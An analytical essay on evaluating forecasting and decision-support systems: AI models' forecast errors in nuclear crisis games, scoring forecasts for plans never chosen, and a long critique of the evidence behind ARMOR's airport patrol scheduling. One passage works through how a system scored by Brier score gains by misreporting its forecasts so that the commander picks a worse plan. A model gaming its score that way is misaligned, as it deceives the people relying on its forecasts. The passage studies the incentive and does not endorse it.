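A model can make good short-term forecasts and still have a bad strategy. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, each model predicted its opponent's next action every turn. On a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war, which is 100 on the scale. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, the game's accident rule raised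 it to 1,000, and Gemini lost. A player who predicted the first 18 turns perfectly and then made Gemini's mistake would have an average error of 47 points, lower than any of the three models' averages.

An average score gives every forecast the same weight, but a few forecasts may decide the contest, and an opponent who wants to deceive has good reason to be predictable until those forecasts come up. A similar problem occurs without an opponent. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that better predictions of the next step don't always go with better control of a task. As with simulators, good average accuracy can hide errors in the situations that matter. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studies the same mismatch in newer systems that learn from images to predict the effects of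 their actions.

Even perfect forecasts do not ensure good decisions. A system could correctly predict that each of its attacks would fail and still order them.

### Forecasts for the plan nobody chose

To show that a plan was the best one available, evaluators would also need to score the forecasts for the alternatives. Suppose a system gives plan A a 60% chance of success and plan B 40%, and the commander chooses A. The forecast for B can't be scored, because nobody carries out B.

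This also gives a system that minimizes its Brier score an incentive to misreport its forecasts. Suppose it estimates that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B only 10%, and the commander always picks the plan with the higher forecast. If it reports both estimates accurately, the commander picks A and the system's expected score is 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the commander picks B, which the system estimates has a 90% chance of failing. Its expected score drops to 0.09 because B's outcome is easier to predict, and the false forecast for A is never scored because A is never tried.

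The same problem affects decision markets, which collect forecasts for each option and use them to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the choice always goes to the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in every case. The remedy is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the choice that produced it. In the example, honest forecasts would then have an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the lie would raise it to 0.63.

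But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker must then sometimes carry out an option that the forecasts rate as worse. A shop could do that with its prices, but no government would deliberately choose a war plan that was forecast to do worse.

Evaluators can still check forecasts about rejected plans for contradictions. If a system gives plan B a 40% chance of opening a port within one week and a 30% chance within two, at least one forecast is wrong, whichever plan the commander chose.

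## A worked case: security patrols at Los Angeles airport

Evaluators often have to combine several methods because none is enough by itself. ARMOR, for example, is a program that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Its evaluators have used calculations, a laboratory game, police records and expert opinion. Taylor and colleagues, some of whom helped to build ARMOR, brought the results together in 2010.

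The airport police began using ARMOR for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog teams that November. In June 2016, almost nine years after ARMOR was first used, the project's leader, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, said that all his team's security applications were still in use, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). By then a company run by his former students had taken over ARMOR. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists it among deployed systems and gives no end date.

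ARMOR calculates its schedules instead of learning them, so its developers had to write down its assumptions as numbers. This makes the assumptions easier to find than those of a learned strategy.

### The police move first

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. Pita, Jain and colleagues show in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* why committing can help. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell below.

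| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Expecting this, the follower plays C, and the leader gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to choosing A or B by a coin toss, and the follower knows this. C now gives the follower an average of 0.5 and D an average of 1, so the follower plays D and the leader averages 3.5.

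At the airport, the police are the leader. The model assumes that attackers know the probability of each arrangement of checkpoints, though not which one is in use today. James Butts, the head of the airport police, said that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). Someone who checked a road once a day for 18 months could estimate how often it has a checkpoint to within about four percentage points. The assumption is therefore reasonable for patient attackers, but not for someone who decides to attack the same day.

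Security experts supply payoffs that depend on the chance of catching an attacker at each place, the damage an attack there would do and the type of attacker. For the dog patrols, the model had four types of attacker and up to 784 ways to place the teams. ARMOR finds the probability for each placement that gives the police the highest expected payoff if every attacker chooses the best target for himself, then draws each day's schedule at random. With three roads and two checkpoints, for instance, it might put the checkpoints on roads A and B 70% of the time and on each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

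Pita, Jain and colleagues say in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the schedule is optimal only "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled". An example from Sinha and colleagues shows how much this condition matters. In it, two guards protect four targets, and the last column gives the best probabilities for the police.

| Target | Police payoff, guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Chance of a guard |
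|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 50% |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 67% |

Every target now gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0. At target 4, for example, he gains 10 a third of the time and loses 5 two-thirds of the time. The model assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one best for the police. Here that is target 1, where the police expect to lose 0.5.

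The next table shows what happens if the experts were wrong but the police keep the same schedule. The last column is for a schedule that guards each target half the time.

| True payoffs | Police payoff, calculated schedule | Police payoff, equal-chance schedule |
|---|---|---|
| As the experts estimated | −0.5 | −6.0 |
| Success at target 4 gains the attacker 12, not 10 | −4.7 | −6.0 |
| Success at target 2 gains the attacker 20 and costs the police 20, not 2 each | −13.7 | −10.5 |

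A small error about target 4 makes the police's expected loss nine times as large, because the attacker switches from the least valuable target to the most valuable one. The calculated schedule is still the better of the two, and only the large error about target 2 reverses the ranking.

### Three dog teams against six

In ARMOR's own model, three dog teams following its schedule did better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. On the Friday of the test week, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. With six teams on ARMOR's schedule, it was 4.50.

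The developers used the experts' payoff estimates both to calculate ARMOR's schedule and to score it in this test. ARMOR's schedule is by construction the best one in the model, so it could not have scored lower than an equal-chance schedule with the same number of teams. The test could measure only the difference between the two scores, which depends on the estimates. Pita and colleagues suggest that ARMOR could reduce the resources an airport needs, but an airport that cut its dog teams from six to three would be relying on the size of that difference.

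Taylor and colleagues also ran sensitivity analyses, which test how much the output changes when an input changes. They multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints. With two, it changed slightly, but its value to the police stayed the same.

This was an easy test to pass. In the four-target example, quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks also leaves the schedule unchanged, because the guards' probabilities there depend on what attackers want, and the test changed only what the police stand to lose. Multiplying every loss by the same number also keeps the targets in the same order of importance, so it can't show what happens if the experts underrated one terminal. Taylor and colleagues warn that errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

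Even when the best schedule barely changes, keeping the old one can greatly increase the expected loss. If the attacker's gain at target 4 is 12 instead of 10, the best schedule guards that target 70% of the time instead of 67%. Police who kept the old schedule would expect to lose 4.7, while the new one would bring the expected loss back to about 0.5.

Two other inputs made little difference. Pita and colleagues varied the mix between two types of attacker from 10% to 90% and found almost no change in the checkpoint probabilities. Taylor and colleagues varied how attackers choose between equally good targets, and the payoff from the dog patrols hardly changed. All these analyses left the experts' estimates of what each attacker wants unchanged, so they couldn't detect errors in those estimates.

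### Students as attackers

To test whether people choose as the model predicts, the developers built a game based on the airport, called "pirates and treasure". Three pirates guarded eight doors, which stood for the airport's eight terminals. A player chose one door, gaining points if it was unguarded and losing points if it was guarded.

Pita et al. (2010) recruited 178 engineering students for the main experiment. Each student started with $8, and each point was worth 15 cents. The students always knew the payoffs, but before choosing they saw either no information about the pirates' habits, five or twenty rounds of guarding, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. According to Taylor and colleagues, ARMOR's method did better than guarding every door with equal probability in every condition they tested, often by a large margin.

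But the full experiment also showed that the method's assumptions about how people choose were wrong. With one of the four sets of payoffs, the method predicted that the pirates would gain 0.39 points per game, but they lost 2.19 against students who knew the exact probabilities. A simple cautious strategy, designed to minimize the worst possible loss, could not have lost more than 1.63 on average. A new method that allowed for imprecise human choices lost only 0.33.

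Only 12.5% of those students chose the door that ARMOR's method had predicted, the rate expected if they had picked from the eight doors at random. The published payoffs suggest why. Six of the doors were equally good for the thief, and the method assumed that he would choose the one that was best for the pirates, but the students had no reason to do so. This assumption made little difference in the airport calculation, but it hurt the method's performance here.

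Pita et al. had designed three of the four sets of payoffs so that pirates would do worse if they departed from the predicted choice. In one of these three, ARMOR's method beat every other method in the original comparison when students knew the probabilities. Pita et al. still concluded that methods that allow for human error could improve security at the airport.

This experiment depends on the assumption that students playing for a few dollars choose targets in roughly the same way as terrorists. It also can't test whether the airport's payoff estimates are right, because the experimenters set the payoffs and told the students what they were.

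### Guns found and officials pleased

In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. One car contained 16 handguns, 4 rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call these results encouraging but not conclusive, and add that the checkpoints appear to be catching potential attackers at a high rate.

The list of stops can't support that last claim. The published record doesn't include the number of cars searched, which is needed to calculate a rate, or how many guns an equal number of searches found before ARMOR. Carrying a gun to an airport also doesn't make someone an attacker. Treating the stops as evidence for the schedule requires assuming that other schedules would have found fewer guns.

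Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, add that the police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after they started using ARMOR. But the airport's security budget had also grown. Previously the police ran one checkpoint a day and kept it in the same place, and afterwards they ran several and moved them around. If the number of checkpoints doubled, arrests could have doubled even if the police chose locations no better than before. The number of travellers, the state of the economy and the number of planned attacks may have changed too.

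The people in charge liked ARMOR. Butts said it "makes travelers safer", and Erroll Southers, an assistant chief, told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months before, partly because of ARMOR. Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Gribben (2008), writing for the university that built ARMOR, reports that Butts said at a meeting with the developers that the six-month trial had been very successful.

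These opinions count as evidence only if the people giving them could tell whether the new program had made the airport safer. They had almost no feedback about attacks, and expert intuition is least reliable without feedback. They could judge practical matters much better, such as whether officers could follow the schedules. An early version of the program planned the dog patrols in such detail that officers disliked it, and the developers replaced it with a looser one.

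Taylor and colleagues also note that the police chose not to change ARMOR's schedules, and take this as a sign of confidence. It may be, but the police may also have left the schedules alone because the software warns users when a change conflicts strongly with its probabilities, or because making no changes is less work.

### The live exercise nobody ran

People often suggest red teaming, in which security staff play attackers and try to get past the real defences. This would test things the model leaves out, such as whether officers at a checkpoint find a hidden weapon.

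Taylor and colleagues explain why the airport had not tested its patrols with mock attacks. Such a test is expensive and needs the airport authorities' approval. Guards who don't know about it may hurt the mock attackers, but telling some of them makes the test less realistic. One attempt is also unlikely to be typical, and nobody can repeat it exactly.

Comparing two schedules this way would take many attempts. If one schedule stops 30% of mock attackers and another stops 50%, the airport would need about 93 attempts against each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller exercise could still improve the model. Twenty attempts to bring a dummy weapon through a checkpoint would estimate the chance of catching it, one of the numbers the experts otherwise have to guess, to within about 22 percentage points. Mock attackers could also plan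 attacks on paper, which puts nobody in danger and may reveal a route the model doesn't include.

### Is a calculation highly accurate?

Taylor and colleagues propose a framework for choosing between tests that classifies each one by type, accuracy, cost and what it measures. The types are mathematical analysis, computer simulation, laboratory studies, natural experiments, exercises at the real site and expert judgement. The last column below is based on their account of the tests done by 2010.

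| Test | Accuracy rating | Cost rating | What it measures | Done for ARMOR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic analysis | High | Low | Expected payoffs, including the effect of more guards | Yes |
| Simulated attacks | High | Low | Attacks on a more detailed model of the site | No |
| Human studies | Medium | Medium | How people choose targets | Yes |
| Foiled attacks | Low | Low | Attacks that security stopped | Gun finds only |
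| Live exercise | Low | High | Whether mock attackers get through | No |
| Expert evaluation | Low | Medium | Overall strengths and flaws | Yes |
| Deterrence estimate | Low | Low | Whether attackers know of a measure and give up | No |
| Cost study | Medium | Low | Money, staff and side effects such as queues | No |

The framework helps to find gaps. For example, nobody had measured whether ARMOR's checkpoints caused more congestion. The framework also includes deterrence, which the other tests mostly miss. Taylor and colleagues suggest giving attackers in the model the option to stay home or go elsewhere. An attacker who moves to another target counts as a success for this airport, though not for the other target.

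The accuracy column is misleading, however, because Taylor and colleagues use it to cover both how realistic a test's assumptions are and how precise and repeatable its results are. A calculation is perfectly repeatable but may be far from reality. In the four-target example, the calculated expected loss is exactly 0.5, but if the calculation is modestly wrong about one target, the true figure is 4.7. A live exercise is realistic, but its results are noisy because it involves few attempts.

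The game-theoretic analysis and the simulated attacks should therefore be rated high for precision and unknown for realism, in separate columns. An airport that chose tests by the published ratings would run the cheap, "highly accurate" calculation and skip the expensive, "inaccurate" exercise, although the exercise is the one that could reveal an error in the calculation.

### Three findings or one?

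Taylor and colleagues argue that running more types of test gives a more reliable estimate of a system's worth. The improvement is smaller if the tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose an evaluator begins with even odds that ARMOR is better than an equal-chance schedule. Three tests then favour ARMOR, and each result is three times as likely if ARMOR really is better as if it isn't. If the tests are independent, the evaluator can multiply:

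odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%

Now suppose all three tests use the same payoff estimates, so that an error in the estimates would make all of them favour ARMOR together. Once the evaluator has seen the first result, the other two add nothing:

odds = 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1, or 75%

Real cases usually fall in between. Say each test favours ARMOR with probability 0.9 if it is better and 0.3 if it isn't, and there is a 50% chance that the tests just repeat each other. The chance that all three favour ARMOR is then

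- if it is better: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.81
- if it isn't: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.16

The odds are about 5 to 1, or 83%. Even a 50% chance of a shared source removes most of the benefit of having three tests instead of one.

Much of the evidence for ARMOR overlaps. The comparison of dog teams and the sensitivity analyses all use the experts' payoffs, so they count as one finding at most. The local officials' approval also overlaps with this evidence, because the airport police supplied the security information behind those payoffs and would naturally find a schedule sensible if it reflected their own view of which terminals matter most. The student game and the Israeli review are more independent. If an evaluator counted each of those two as 3 to 1 in favour and ignored everything else, the probability would be 90%. The gun finds should hardly change that figure, because without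 a comparison rate they are about as likely under one schedule as under another.

### Better than before, by an unknown amount

The best-supported claim about ARMOR is that its schedules are better than the ones they replaced. The police used to rotate checkpoints in a fixed order, such as repeating roads 2, 3 and 1. An attacker who had worked out the order could always choose a road without a checkpoint. If one checkpoint were placed at random among three roads, he would meet it a third of the time. An attacker who hadn't watched and picked a road at random would meet it a third of the time under either system. Random placement is therefore never worse in this example, and it is much better against someone who watches. This conclusion doesn't depend on any estimate of what a target is worth.

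The claim that ARMOR is better than equal-chance scheduling is also plausible, but only with the added assumptions that the experts are roughly right about which targets attackers prefer and which attacks would do the most damage. The student game supports giving more protection to more valuable targets, but other methods often did better in it, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that ARMOR's schedule is the best available.

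None of the evidence measures whether ARMOR reduced the risk of an attack, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. The model's payoffs don't measure this either, because they are experts' ratings and not counts of attacks or lives. Southers may have been right that the airport had become safer, but his statement doesn't separate ARMOR's effect from that of a larger budget.

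The police could answer a more modest question from their own records. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests made by other methods over time, though the airport treats those figures as sensitive. Because ARMOR chooses checkpoints at random, the police could also estimate what a different schedule would have found. Suppose ARMOR put a checkpoint on road A on 80 days and on road B on 20, and the police found 8 guns on A and 4 on B, or one every ten days on A and one every five days on B. If drivers' habits stayed the same, a schedule that gave each road an equal chance would have found about 15 guns in those 100 days instead of 12. ARMOR's schedule could still be better, because it puts checkpoints where an attack would do the most harm, and those may not be the roads where most drivers carry guns.
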